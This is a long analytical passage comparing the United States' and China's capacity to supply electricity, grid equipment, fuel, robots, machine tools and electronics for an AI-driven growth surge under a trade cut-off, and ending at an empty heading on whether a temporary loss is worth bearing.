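China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its coal plants could produce considerably more than they do now. Spare electricity would help a country cut off from imports, but only for a while. After that, growth would depend on building power plants and grid equipment from domestically made parts and finding fuel to run them. China makes far more of the equipment, while the United States has far more oil and gas.

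### Could China power 280 gigawatts of data centres?

Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of AI data centres, more than twice the American figure. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The estimate counts the electricity left over after ordinary growth in demand, and it includes plants that have not opened yet. In the near term, much of the electricity would come from existing coal plants, most of which run less than half the time.

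Chinese processors would get less computing out of this electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, built from Ascend 910C processors, uses 2.5 times as much energy as NVIDIA's GB200 system for the same amount of computing. China's supply would therefore do the work of

280 / 2.5 = 112 gigawatts

of data centres with American hardware, which Goujon and colleagues round to 110. They consider this enough to match the total computing power of the United States in 2030.

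The calculation assumes that the ratio, which comes from a comparison published in April 2025, will stay near 2.5 until 2030. If NVIDIA's chips became 40% more efficient each year and Huawei's only 20%, the ratio would reach 2.5 × (1.4/1.2)⁵ ≈ 5.4 after five years. China's electricity would then be equivalent to only 52 gigawatts powering NVIDIA's chips. The ratio could also fall, since Huawei's newer chips support the compact number formats that save energy on NVIDIA's. A trade cut-off would slow American progress too, because the United States can't make NVIDIA's 3nm processors until TSMC's second Phoenix plant opens. This makes a ratio near 2.5 more plausible without trade than with it.

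The correction applies only to computing. A robot factory needs about the same amount of power in either country, so China would have the full 280 gigawatts for the physical side of a growth explosion.

Both countries may also have more usable power than the estimate suggests, because Goujon and colleagues count only electricity that costs $80 per megawatt-hour or less. At that price, a year's power for a one-gigawatt data centre running continuously costs about $700 million. Building and equipping the data centre costs around $40 billion, so its owner could afford to pay several times as much for power. Using more expensive power would help the United States more, because it has a greater shortage of cheap power and plenty of gas for small, inefficient generators.

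### How long would the spare power last?

Running 280 gigawatts continuously for a year takes about 2,450 terawatt-hours. China generated 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, so the available supply is about a quarter of that. If the country's total demand for electricity doubled every year, the supply would last

log₂(1 + 2,450 / 9,500) ≈ 0.33 years

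or four months. The American figure, at most 140 gigawatts, is a similar share of American output and would also last about four months.

Data centres alone would take much longer to use it up, because both countries would be short of processors. An Ascend 910C or a Blackwell draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. If China made 6 million Ascends in 2027, the most optimistic estimate, they would add about 12 gigawatts of demand. The 5 million Blackwells a year that the Phoenix plant could supply with silicon would add about 10 gigawatts. Factories, mines and robots would strain the power supply much more once they started to multiply.

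### Transformers and the steel inside them

A new power plant is of little use until transformers connect it to the grid. To send power *P* at voltage *V*, a line needs a current of *P*/*V*, and the heat it loses is

loss = *P*²*R* / *V*²

where *R* is the resistance of the wire. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth. Large power transformers therefore raise the voltage at the power plant and lower it again near a city or data centre, and smaller distribution transformers lower it further for each building. Each has two coils around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetises the core back and forth, which produces a voltage in the other coil.

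American factories met 20% of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of that for distribution transformers, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie gives matching import shares. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) puts the import share of distribution transformers lower, at 25% to 30%, but that figure comes from a 2023 estimate.

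Many transformers assembled in the United States also have foreign cores. The Congressional Research Service reports that manufacturers import 50% to 75% of the cores for American distribution transformers. If American plants assemble 50% to 75% of the transformers, and 25% to 50% of those have American cores, then about 13% to 38% of the country's supply has an American core.

The steel for these cores is hard to make. Mills roll and heat this grain-oriented steel so that its crystals line up, which lets the core change its magnetism with little loss of energy. One company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes nearly all the American supply. U.S. Steel has a mill in Arkansas that could be upgraded to make it, and a Japanese-owned plant in South Carolina makes an alternative called amorphous metal. The federal government has put a 50% tariff on imported electrical steel and cores, which may encourage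 new mills but for now raises the price of transformers.

Buyers already wait an average of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid, according to a 2025 survey cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner. pv magazine (2026) reports that waits for the largest units run up to four years and that demand for power-plant transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025. Waits for distribution transformers are shorter, having fallen from two years to about 30 weeks by mid-2025.

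Companies are expanding their American plants, though slowly compared with demand:

- **Hitachi Energy** is investing $528 million in a Mississippi factory for medium-sized power transformers, which will start production in 2029, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*.
- **Siemens Energy** plans to add American transformer capacity by 2027.
- **GE Vernova**, the largest American maker of power equipment, is spending $34.5 million to expand a plant in Louisiana, as Lutz (2026), in *GE Vernova to spend $34.5M expanding Louisiana transformer manufacturing capacity*, reports.

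Power Magazine puts total announced investment in North American transformer plants at nearly $1.8 billion. RMI points out that most of the recent money is going into final assembly, which does little to increase the supply of steel and copper. In April 2026 President Trump called the nation's capacity to make grid equipment "dangerously limited" in a *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026). The determination allows the government to finance new production.

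### How bad could the American shortage get?

Yao and Dvorkin (2026), of Johns Hopkins University, model the shortage to 2030 in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. They estimate how much equipment the grid will need and compare the metal required to make it with the metal available. They project that if electricity demand grows quickly, the United States will be short of 14.5% of the transformers it needs in 2030 and 28.5% of all grid equipment, which includes inverters and backup power systems. Data centres account for as much as two thirds of the expected shortages, according to Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*.

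Yao and Dvorkin also tested a trade disruption that removed 70% of the metal supplied by countries outside the main American alliances. The transformer shortage rose to 25%, and the overall shortage to 36.2%. A complete cut-off would be much worse, because it would also stop metal from allies and all the finished transformers the United States now imports.

In Yao and Dvorkin's model, copper runs short first, from 2027, but this is less convincing as a forecast for an emergency. They had no good data on factory capacity, so they used metals as a proxy and assumed equipment makers would get a share of the supply based on past use. All the transformers in their high-growth case for 2030 would need about 49,000 tonnes of copper, only 2% or 3% of what the country uses, and a government could divert that much from house building. Converting ordinary steel mills to make grain-oriented steel would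 be harder, and transformer factories already struggle to hire the skilled winders they need.

Some remedies would be quick. RMI counts more than 80,000 transformer designs in use, and a government could limit factories to a few dozen, which would let them work faster. Utilities could also load transformers according to their actual temperature instead of a fixed limit. Yao and Dvorkin find that if this reduced the need for new transformers by 10%, the 2030 shortage would fall from 14.5% to 5%. But if demand doubled every year, its growth would cancel a 10% saving in less than two months.

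China has no comparable shortage. It is the world's largest producer of transformers and grain-oriented steel, and exports transformers in large numbers. Until recently it imported some specialised parts for its highest-voltage lines, such as the switches that adjust a transformer's voltage under load, but Chinese companies now make these too. China also makes its own switchgear, the equipment that disconnects a faulty part of the grid, whereas the United States imports more switchgear than it exports.

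### Turbines, panels, batteries and reactors

The table extends the comparison to generating equipment. As before, "little" means less than about 15% of a country's needs, and "part" means more than that. Most entries without a percentage are judgements.

| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | About 20% | Nearly all |
| Distribution transformers | 50–75% assembled, 13–38% with home-made cores | Nearly all |
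| Electrical steel for cores | Part | All |
| Switchgear | Part | Nearly all |
| Heavy gas turbines | Nearly all | Part |
| Solar polysilicon | Part | All |
| Solar cells | Part | All |
| Battery cells | Part | All |
| Battery materials | Little | Most |
| Largest reactor forgings | Little | All |
| Uranium | Little | Little |
| Uranium enrichment | Part | All |

Gas turbines are the main American strength. GE Vernova builds heavy turbines in South Carolina, and American companies cast many of the world's turbine blades. The blades of a heavy turbine sit in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so foundries cast each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy with cooling channels inside, and coat it with a ceramic that contains yttrium. Yttrium is a weakness, because the United States imports all of it and China is the main source.

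These factories are full. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). If the company could no longer export, it could give foreign customers' places in the queue to American buyers. That would shorten the Americans' wait, but total production would stay the same.

China has long built heavy gas turbines under licence from foreign companies and imported the hot parts that are hardest to make. It has developed its own 50-megawatt turbine and has been testing a 300-megawatt one. But losing access to foreign turbines would matter little, because gas supplies only about 3% of China's electricity and Chinese companies make everything needed for coal plants.

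China makes more than 80% of the world's solar supply at every stage from polysilicon to finished panels. The United States can assemble most of the panels it installs, but has much less capacity to make the cells inside them and very little to make solar wafers. First Solar, a large American manufacturer, avoids the polysilicon supply chain by depositing a thin film of cadmium telluride on glass. The American Clean Power Association's *American Energy Manufacturing* counts 70 new clean-energy factories in a year, with the most progress in the later stages of solar and storage manufacturing.

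Batteries store solar power for use at night and smooth sudden swings in a data centre's demand. China supplies about two thirds of the world's battery materials (a score of 2.7 in the Rhodium index), and the whole G7+ supplies a tenth (a score of 0.4). The United States has several large battery plants, many of them Korean- or Japanese-owned, but they depend on imported electrode materials, including refined lithium and graphite. For backup power in data centres, the United States could return to lead-acid batteries, which American companies make largely from recycled lead. Gas plants could supply power at night in place of batteries.

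Reactors would matter less, because even a fast builder needs about five years to finish one. CSIS notes that China has recently started building more reactors than the rest of the world combined. The United States has more in operation, but it can no longer forge the largest pressure vessels, and it enriches only about a third of the uranium it uses. Both countries import most of their uranium. Since a load of fuel lasts 18 months or more and both hold stocks, their reactors could run for some years without imports. A shortage would eventually hurt the United States more, because it gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power, while China gets about 5%.

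### Oil, gas and coal

The United States produces more oil and more gas than any other country, and it exports more of each than it imports. It still imports about 6 million barrels of crude oil a day, much of it heavy Canadian oil that suits its refineries. Without this oil, refiners would have to use the lighter American crude that is now exported, and some refineries would run less efficiently.

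The US gas surplus could fuel a large increase in power generation, though the turbines would take years longer to obtain than the gas. In 2025 the United States exported about 15 billion cubic feet of gas a day in liquefied form. A billion cubic feet a day can fuel about 6.6 gigawatts of efficient gas plants, so these exports could fuel about 100 gigawatts.

China depends heavily on imported oil. In 2025 it pumped about 4.3 million barrels a day and imported about 11 million. It also imported around 40% of its gas, mostly for heating and industry. It depends much less on imported coal. It mined about 4.8 billion tonnes in 2025 and imported only about half a billion.

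Losing imported oil would barely affect China's electricity supply, because oil generates less than 1% of it. Coal provides more than half, and most of the rest comes from hydro, wind, solar and nuclear power. At the start of 2026, China also had roughly 1.2 billion barrels of crude in storage, enough to replace imports for about three and a half months, or longer with rationing.

The damage would come from shortages of diesel and chemicals. If refiners turned about half of China's own crude into diesel, they would make about 2 million barrels a day, but the country normally uses nearly 4 million. The government could ban most petrol driving without stopping the factories. But lorries, tractors, excavators and mining machines would have to share about half the usual diesel, and farms would need priority. Plastics makers would lose much of their raw material, although China already makes some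 plastics and liquid fuel from coal.

China can replace oil with electricity faster than most countries. Most of its rail freight already runs on electric lines, more than half of its new cars are electric or plug-in hybrids, and electric lorries are selling quickly. Replacing all its heavy lorries would take eight or nine years at recent sales of about a million a year, but it might take only two or three if the car industry were converted to build them.

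Getting all 280 gigawatts from coal plants would take about 1.1 billion tonnes of coal a year, and replacing coal imports would take another half a billion, so miners would have to increase output by about a third. The reserves are large enough, but many of the big open-pit mines rely on diesel trucks, so the oil shortage would slow the coal supply.

### What runs short as demand keeps doubling

A rough calculation shows how fast each country could add electricity with its existing factories, assuming that everything they make is used domestically and that the grid can connect it.

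| New supply each year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels with home-made cells | 20 GW, under 1% of present output | 1,000 GW, about 12% |
| Main type of fuel-burning plant | 20 GW of gas turbines, about 3% | 80 GW of coal plants, about 5% |
| Total | About 4% | About 17% |

Solar panels produce far less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than coal or gas plants because the sun is often low or absent. If the equipment factories grew at the same rate as electricity output, China would take four to five years to double its electricity supply and the United States about 18. Neither country is close to doubling its supply every year. To do that, each would first have to build many more factories for generating equipment.

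Large transformers would be the first shortage in the United States. The country would lose four fifths of its supply on the first day, and utilities would need much of the rest to replace old units that fail. Data centres could avoid part of the problem by building gas plants next door, since power that travels a short distance needs fewer changes of voltage, but turbines would then run short within a year or two. Even if data centres got all 20 gigawatts of turbines each year, the new factories and mines would still need a larger grid.

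In China, diesel would run short first, within months. The power system would keep running longer, but the idle coal plants would soon be in use, and growth would then depend mainly on solar panels. Making 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year would take 9,000 tonnes of silver, at about 9 tonnes per gigawatt. China mines only about 3,300 tonnes a year, enough for roughly 370 gigawatts unless manufacturers switched to copper contacts, as several have begun to do.

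## Who can build the robots, machine tools and electronics?

Factories need machines to make turbines, transformers and chipmaking equipment, so in a growth explosion those machines have to multiply too. A country can do this without imports only if its robots and machine tools can make more robots and machine tools. China makes most of this equipment for itself. The United States imports most of its robots and circuit boards, though its companies lead in the software that controls robots. Both countries depend on Japan and Germany for the most precise machine tools.

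Suppose a country's factories build new robots equal to a share *p* of its fleet each year, while a share *d* wears out. The fleet then grows at the rate

*g* = *p* − *d*

If the country bought all its robots abroad, *p* falls to zero when imports stop, and the fleet starts to shrink even if mines and power plants run well. The same applies to lathes and grinding machines.

### Robots in use and robots made

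Chinese factories had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024 and American factories had 393,700, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). China installed 295,000 that year. In 2025 it installed 354,000, or 59% of the world total, and the United States installed almost 38,500, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Adding the 2025 installations to the 2024 totals, without subtracting retired robots, gives at most about 2.38 million robots in China and 432,000 in the United States.

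The United States has more robots per worker. In 2024 its manufacturers had 307 for every 10,000 employees, according to Computer & Automation, while the International Federation of Robotics gives 166 for China. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* uses an older figure of 470 for China, which is still in circulation. Dividing each country's robot fleet by its density implies about 122 million manufacturing workers in China and 13 million in the United States. China would therefore also have far more people to do the work that robots can't yet do.

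Chinese companies supplied 195,000, or 55%, of the robots installed in China in 2025. Their share fell from 57% a year earlier because foreign suppliers' installations grew faster, by 27% (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026). Carmakers are probably a large part of the reason. They installed 38% more robots than in 2024, and *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese suppliers provide only 31% of the robots in the car industry. If that share held, carmakers' extra purchases would explain almost half of the foreign suppliers' gain.

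Chinese suppliers do better in other industries, providing 59% of the robots in electronics, 80% in food and drink, and reportedly all of them in textiles. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that companies may exaggerate their purchases to collect subsidies. However, the 55% figure is based on brand, and several foreign brands, including ABB and Fanuc, have factories in China. The share of robots made in China is therefore higher, although many of them contain imported parts.

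Most American robot hardware comes from Japan and Europe. ABB assembles some robots in Michigan, but the country has no large domestic maker of factory robots. New installations in 2024 equalled 9% of the American fleet, but the fleet grew by only 3%, which implies that about 6% of the robots left service. At that rate, the fleet would halve in about 11 years without replacements. This estimate is approximate because the federation assumes a fixed service life, and American companies could keep old robots running longer. But repairs would only slow the decline, and a growth explosion requires the fleet to double repeatedly.

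### Inside a humanoid robot

Robots that could do most human jobs would need more joints than a factory arm has. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that a humanoid's parts cost $30,000 to $150,000. Actuators, the units that move the joints, account for 40% to 60% of that cost. Sensors make up 10% to 20%, computing and control 10% to 15%, and the frame and battery 5% to 10% each. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its newest hands.

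An actuator combines a motor with a reducer or a screw, and usually includes bearings, an encoder that measures the joint's position, and control electronics. The table lists some of the companies that make the main parts. It shows which parts each country has producers for, but not how much of the country's needs they can meet.

| Part | Made in the United States | Made in China | Important foreign suppliers |
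|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Kollmorgen and others | Many companies, on a very large scale | Yaskawa, Panasonic (Japan), Siemens (Germany) |
| Magnets | MP Materials, starting up | About 90% of world output | Japan |
| Reducers | Harmonic Drive's Massachusetts plant | Leaderdrive and others | Nabtesco, Harmonic Drive (Japan) |
| Roller screws | Exlar, in small numbers | Several newer companies | SKF (Sweden) |
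| Precision bearings | Timken, RBC | Many companies | SKF (Sweden), NSK (Japan) |
| Force sensors | ATI | Several smaller companies | OnRobot (Denmark) |
| Cameras and lidar | Few at scale | Sunny Optical, Hesai | Sony (Japan) |
| Battery cells | Several large plants, many foreign-owned | About 80% of world output | LG (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) |
| Main processor | NVIDIA's designs, made in Asia | Rockchip's designs, made abroad | Samsung (South Korea), TSMC (Taiwan) |

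Motors are the easiest actuator parts to obtain, because carmakers and factories already use them in large numbers. SemiAnalysis finds that no country dominates servo motors, which adjust their own position. The magnets inside motors are harder to replace. If a humanoid needs about 3 kilograms of magnets, the 10,000 tonnes that MP Materials plans to make each year could equip about 3 million humanoids a year, but only if no other industry used any.

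Reducers are harder to make. Many humanoid joints use a strain-wave gear, which has a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on the outside. The cup sits inside a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, so that the cup's teeth mesh with the ring on two opposite sides. Each turn of the plug shifts the cup by the difference in teeth. With *N* teeth on the cup and *M* on the ring, the gear slows the motor by a factor of

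*N* / (*M* − *N*)

If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring around it has 202, the gear ratio is 200 / 2 = 100, so the joint turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor, with almost a hundred times the turning force. But the cup bends with every turn of the motor, so small flaws in its steel or teeth soon make it crack or lose accuracy.

The American engineer C. Walton Musser invented the strain-wave gear in the 1950s, but the Japanese company Harmonic Drive became the leading maker. Nabtesco, also Japanese, supplies nearly 60% of the sturdier gearboxes used in medium and large industrial robots. China's largest strain-wave maker, Leaderdrive, has caught up quickly. Goujon and colleagues cite a claim by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that Leaderdrive's gears match Harmonic Drive's in quality and cost 30% less. However, Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* says Chinese component makers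 are still working to close a gap in precision.

Some humanoids use planetary roller screws to push and pull their limbs. Threaded rollers surround the screw and spread the load over many points of contact, so a thin screw can carry a lot of weight. Few companies can grind all these threads accurately enough. McKinsey considers roller screws an even worse bottleneck than strain-wave gears, whereas Denain and Rivière found that reducers, which include strain-wave gears, would run out first. Designers can avoid some of these parts, for example by using cycloidal gears, a type of reducer that McKinsey says is easier to mass-produce.

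The United States is relatively strong in force sensors, which measure how hard a robot is pushing and which ATI makes in North Carolina. Each sensor needs careful calibration, and McKinsey finds that little of the production is automated, so output would be hard to increase quickly. China makes 40% of the precision bearings and encoders in humanoids, according to McKinsey figures in RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026). Its car and electronics factories already use similar parts, so it has a broad base for expansion.

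Processors are a less obvious Chinese weakness. SemiAnalysis says the G1 humanoid, made by the Chinese company Unitree, has no American components. But Samsung makes its Rockchip-designed processor on an 8nm process, so the robot still depends on imports. SMIC could probably make a replacement on its 7nm line. If the die were as large as a phone processor, each wafer would yield about 350 good dies, and a million robots would need about 2,800 wafers, less than 0.5% of the annual 7nm output implied by the Ascend estimates. American robot makers often use NVIDIA's Jetson modules, whose chips also come from Asia, but Samsung's plant in Texas is due to make Tesla's own robot processor.

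### What a robot costs without Chinese parts

Replacing every Chinese part in the second-generation Optimus would raise its component cost from $46,000 to $131,000, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited by Goujon and colleagues. Global Times reports that the head of the American robotics company OpenMind also says a humanoid without Chinese suppliers costs 2.85 times as much, but this is probably the same estimate, since 131 / 46 is 2.85. SemiAnalysis finds that building a copy of a common Danish robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China.

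These higher costs alone would not rule out fast growth. If a humanoid does $240,000 worth of work a year, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, it recovers a cost of $46,000 in a little over two months and a cost of $131,000 in six and a half months. But the Morgan Stanley estimate excludes only Chinese suppliers, so the more expensive robot can still contain Japanese gears and Taiwanese electronics. Nobody seems to have published the cost of an Optimus made entirely from American parts. The few American plants that make certain parts, such as reducers, could not fill large orders at any price.

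A new American rule creates a mild version of this problem. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates electronic devices, blocked new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs from the American market (Miller, 2026, *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*). Companies can still import models that the FCC had already authorised, and they can apply for exemptions (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*). According to Global Times, more than 65% of the component value of new advanced robots assembled in the United States must be domestic in 2028, and more than 75% in 2029. Actuators make up at least 40% of component costs, so a robot with imported actuators would fall short of the 2028 minimum.

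Some American companies are replacing Chinese suppliers with Taiwanese ones, which now offer complete actuator modules, according to *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026). The switch reduces the risk from a Chinese embargo but would not help if all imports stopped.

Chinese companies already make far more humanoid robots than American ones. Unitree and another Chinese company, Agibot, made about 10,000 between them in 2025, while the leading American companies made a few hundred, according to a New York Times report cited by Global Times. Global Times also cites a Forbes figure of 97% for the Chinese share of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Many of these robots went to researchers, demonstrations and trials, so the figures are better evidence of the ability to build robots than of the work the robots do.

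### Machines that make machines

Machine tools cut, drill and grind metal into precise shapes. They make the gears and bearings for robots, the moulds for plastic parts, and most of the parts of other machine tools. China makes roughly 30% of the world's machine tools by value, and Germany and Japan together make about a quarter. American plants make less than a tenth of the world's total and, by value, somewhat more than half of the machine tools the United States uses.

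A machine tool tends to pass its own errors on to what it makes. If the rail that guides a cutting head is slightly bent, the head cuts a slightly bent surface. A country can still build more precise machines than it already has, using methods toolmakers developed in the 19th century. For example, a worker can make a flat metal plate without a flat reference by rubbing three plates together in pairs and scraping away the high spots. Two plates can fit together even if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all fit one another only if they are flat. Modern toolmakers combine similar hand work with lasers that measure the remaining errors and software that corrects for them. Experienced workers hold much of this knowledge, which makes it slow to acquire.

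The most advanced machine tools move the cutter and the workpiece along five axes at once, so they can cut complicated shapes such as turbine blades. They need accurate spindles, guides and controllers. Fanuc in Japan and Siemens and Heidenhain in Germany make most of the best controllers. McKinsey names Bosch Rexroth of Germany, THK of Japan and Hiwin of Taiwan as the main makers of linear guides, the rails that moving parts slide along in both machine tools and robots.

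China makes nearly all the simpler machine tools it needs, but Chinese companies supply well under half of the best five-axis machines and controllers used there. A few firms, such as Kede in Dalian, make both. If imports stopped, Chinese factories could keep making motors, frames and ordinary gears in huge numbers. The most accurate reducers and bearings would be harder to make, because the grinding machines that finish them often come from Germany, Switzerland and Japan.

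The United States has a smaller machine-tool industry with some unusual strengths. Haas makes large numbers of mid-priced machines and their controllers in California. Gleason, in New York State, is one of the world's leading makers of machines for cutting and grinding gears. Drake, a small Ohio company, builds thread grinders that can make roller screws. Mazak, a Japanese company, has a large plant in Kentucky. All of them buy some parts abroad, but the country could use their machines to start making the robot parts it lacks.

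Losing imports of machine tools would hurt less at first than losing imports of photoresist or memory, because a well-kept machine lasts for 15 years or more. Both countries could also run their existing machines for more hours. Once they needed far more machines, China would have the advantage, because it already produces several times as many as the United States.

### Circuit boards, optical links and servers

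Robots and data centres both need circuit boards. To make one, a factory etches copper wiring onto thin sheets of glass cloth and resin, presses the sheets together, and drills and plates holes to connect the layers. The boards in AI servers often have more than 20 layers, and one misplaced hole can ruin a board. The United States makes only about 4% of the world's circuit boards, down from around 30% in 2000, and many of its plants specialise in small orders for the military. China makes more than half. The entries in the table are judgements, on the same rough scale as in the earlier tables.

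| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Boards for AI servers | Little | Nearly all |
| Optical modules | Little | Most |
| Lasers for the fastest modules | Most | Part |
| Server assembly | Part | All |

Optical modules plug into network equipment and turn electrical signals into light for the fibres between racks. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the largest suppliers to American data centres, partly from factories in Southeast Asia. The American companies Coherent and Lumentum make many of the fastest lasers, with plants in Texas and California as well as abroad. Broadcom and Marvell, also American, design the chips that process the signals, and TSMC makes them. An isolated United States would have lasers but few plants to assemble the modules. China could assemble them but would be short of the best lasers and chips. It could make do with slower modules,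 though it would need more of them.

China also makes more of the equipment for networks outside the data centre. Huawei and ZTE together had 40% of the $14.5 billion market for optical transport equipment in 2024 and a third of the market for service-provider routers, according to Goujon and colleagues. American companies such as Cisco and Ciena design competing equipment but make much of it in Asia and Mexico.

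The final assembly of servers is the easiest of these steps to move. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers for American customers, mainly in Taiwan and Mexico. Their plants in Texas can assemble and test a rack but can't make its boards, connectors and power supplies. Lower wages elsewhere have not drawn much electronics assembly away from China, because local suppliers matter more than wages. China's share of world laptop and tablet exports fell only from 69% to 67% between 2017 and 2023, although Goujon and colleagues find that its factory workers earn more than twice as much as Vietnam's.

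### How much could better robot control help?

American companies seem to have the better software for general-purpose robots. Goujon and colleagues say the United States and its allies have an edge in the AI software that will run autonomous robots, and attribute it to the bloc's lead in advanced chips. Global Times reports that executives at American robotics companies say a robot's brain may come from the United States but its body is probably made in China.

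Control software for factory work usually has to be around 99.99% reliable, according to SemiAnalysis. A robot that makes one attempt every 30 seconds and succeeds 96% of the time fails about every 12 minutes. If a worker takes a minute to fix each failure, one person can look after about a dozen robots. That would save a lot of labour, but each additional dozen robots would need another worker. With a success rate of 99.99%, the same robot would run for more than three days between failures.

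In February 2026, Grant-Chapman and colleagues judged that China's leading robot companies were years away at best from true autonomy, and noted that a person steers the robot remotely in many demonstrations. But China has more robots in use, so its companies can collect more of the movement data used to train control models.

American research on robot control also relies on Chinese hardware. The Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, looked at 31 research papers led by American universities and found that 28 relied on Unitree's robots, according to Global Times. Levine, a co-founder of the American robotics software company Physical Intelligence, says that much of the hardware used in research comes from China. If the supply were cut off, laboratories could continue to train models with the robots they have, but they would struggle to replace broken robots or test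 on new ones.

Better control could make up for weak hardware. It can correct for loose gears and cheap bearings by measuring the error and adjusting the motor, so robots could use parts too crude for a traditional factory arm. It can also let a simpler machine, such as an arm on wheels, do a job that would otherwise need a humanoid with 50 actuators in its hands. And it could run existing lathes and grinding machines overnight, which would help most in a country short of machinists.

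### Is China the only country in position?

SemiAnalysis argued in early 2025 that only China is positioned to automate its whole industry. It says Chinese companies can improve designs faster because they get parts sooner. A robot company in Shenzhen can get a new part from a nearby factory within hours, while an American company that orders prototypes from Asia may wait weeks. SemiAnalysis considers this a main reason the Chinese company DJI beat the American camera maker GoPro in drones. In its account, large orders then make each part cheaper, and robots start to build robots, which lowers costs again. The cheaper robots spread to every other industry, and by then rivals can hardly catch up.

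One of its examples is a plant in Guangdong where KUKA, a German robot maker that a Chinese company bought in 2016, uses robots to build robots. The plant finished one about every half hour, and a director thought it could reach one a minute. At that rate, running without a break, it would make about 526,000 a year, compared with the roughly 600,000 installed worldwide in 2025. But at six joints per arm, it would also need more than 3 million reducers a year, plus motors, bearings and controllers, so final assembly could speed up thirtyfold only if the parts suppliers did too.

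A cut-off would strengthen the argument about nearby suppliers, because Chinese companies would keep their suppliers and American companies would lose most of theirs. It would somewhat weaken the rest, because China's carmakers, the most demanding users of robots, still get more than two thirds of them from foreign brands, and China's best gears depend partly on foreign grinding machines. SemiAnalysis also overstates how automated Chinese industry already is. It says a Xiaomi phone factory has no human employees, while Grant-Chapman and colleagues say more carefully that a similar car plant can theoretically run without people.

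The best case for the United States is that control software is the scarcest input, and that without it China's millions of robots will remain limited to repetitive jobs. If American software made each robot three times as useful, the American fleet of about 400,000 would do the work of 1.2 million. But better software would raise output once, whereas the ability to build robots determines how fast output grows. A rival that doubled its fleet every year would cancel a threefold advantage in about 1.6 years (log₂ 3). Software is also easier to copy than a gear factory, and Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones.

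Better robot control would have a lasting effect if it also helped the United States build machines faster. That is possible because American plants already make at least a few of almost every mechanical part a robot needs, as well as the machine tools to produce more. The country is in a weaker position in lithography, where it makes no leading-edge scanners. SemiAnalysis is therefore too pessimistic in treating China as the only contender. But China could begin multiplying its robots with its existing factories, while the United States would first have to use its advantage in software to build up the supply of reducers, screws, motors and circuit boards.

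## How quickly could each country replace what it now imports?

A country that loses an import might need anywhere from a few months to several decades to replace it, depending on whether it lacks the design, the hands-on skill, the machines, the permits or the building. Cheap AI labour would greatly shorten some of these delays but hardly affect others.

### What AI labour could speed up

| What is missing | Example | Work AI could speed up | What would still take time |
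|---|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | Layout of a memory die | Nearly all of it | Trying the design on a real production line |
| Process skill | Settings that give a clean etch | Planning tests and reading results | Running each test |
| Equipment | Scanners, magnet presses | Designing replacements | Building them, and the machines that build them |
| Permits | Waste-water licence for a refinery | Studies and paperwork | Field measurements, political consent |
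| Construction | Clean room, mine | Scheduling, guiding workers | Digging, installing and testing |

Most projects combine several of these, which limits the total saving. If a project takes *T* years, a share *s* of that time goes on work that AI can do, and AI does this work *k* times as fast, the new time is

*T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If half of an eight-year mining project goes to studies, plans and applications, AI that did all of that work ten times as fast would shorten the project to 4.4 years, and infinitely fast AI would shorten it only to four. Robots could speed up the digging and building, but a country short of robots would have to make them first. Davidson and Hadshar note that new factories usually take one to two years to build, though very ambitious ones have taken less than one. They expect that building a factory in weeks would be extremely expensive and probably require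 new technology.

Process skill is harder to judge, because it comes from trial and error. A wafer takes two or three months to pass through an advanced chip plant. If engineers need ten rounds of wafers, each depending on the results of the last, they need about two years however fast they analyse the data. They can save time by testing a few steps separately, and better engineers need fewer rounds.

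In 2023, the American toolmaker Lam Research published a small experiment in which engineers and optimisation algorithms competed to tune a simulated etching process at the lowest cost. The best engineer usually beat the algorithms, but when the engineer did the early rounds and an algorithm did the rest, the cost fell by about half. The algorithms used no knowledge of chemistry, so current AI systems would probably do better. However, the simulation returned results immediately, which a real etching tool can't do.

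Equipment may be the slowest import to replace, because building a missing machine often requires other missing machines. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* gives an example from magnet-making. The best magnets need a step called grain boundary diffusion, which puts heavy rare earths only at the edges of the metal's crystals, where they are most effective. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. A country without that supplier would have to build the equipment before it could finish the magnet plant. If each level of suppliers takes 18 months to build and has to wait for the level below, three levels take four and a half years.

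Permits are the easiest delay to remove, since a government can waive them in an emergency.

### Is a temporary loss worth bearing?

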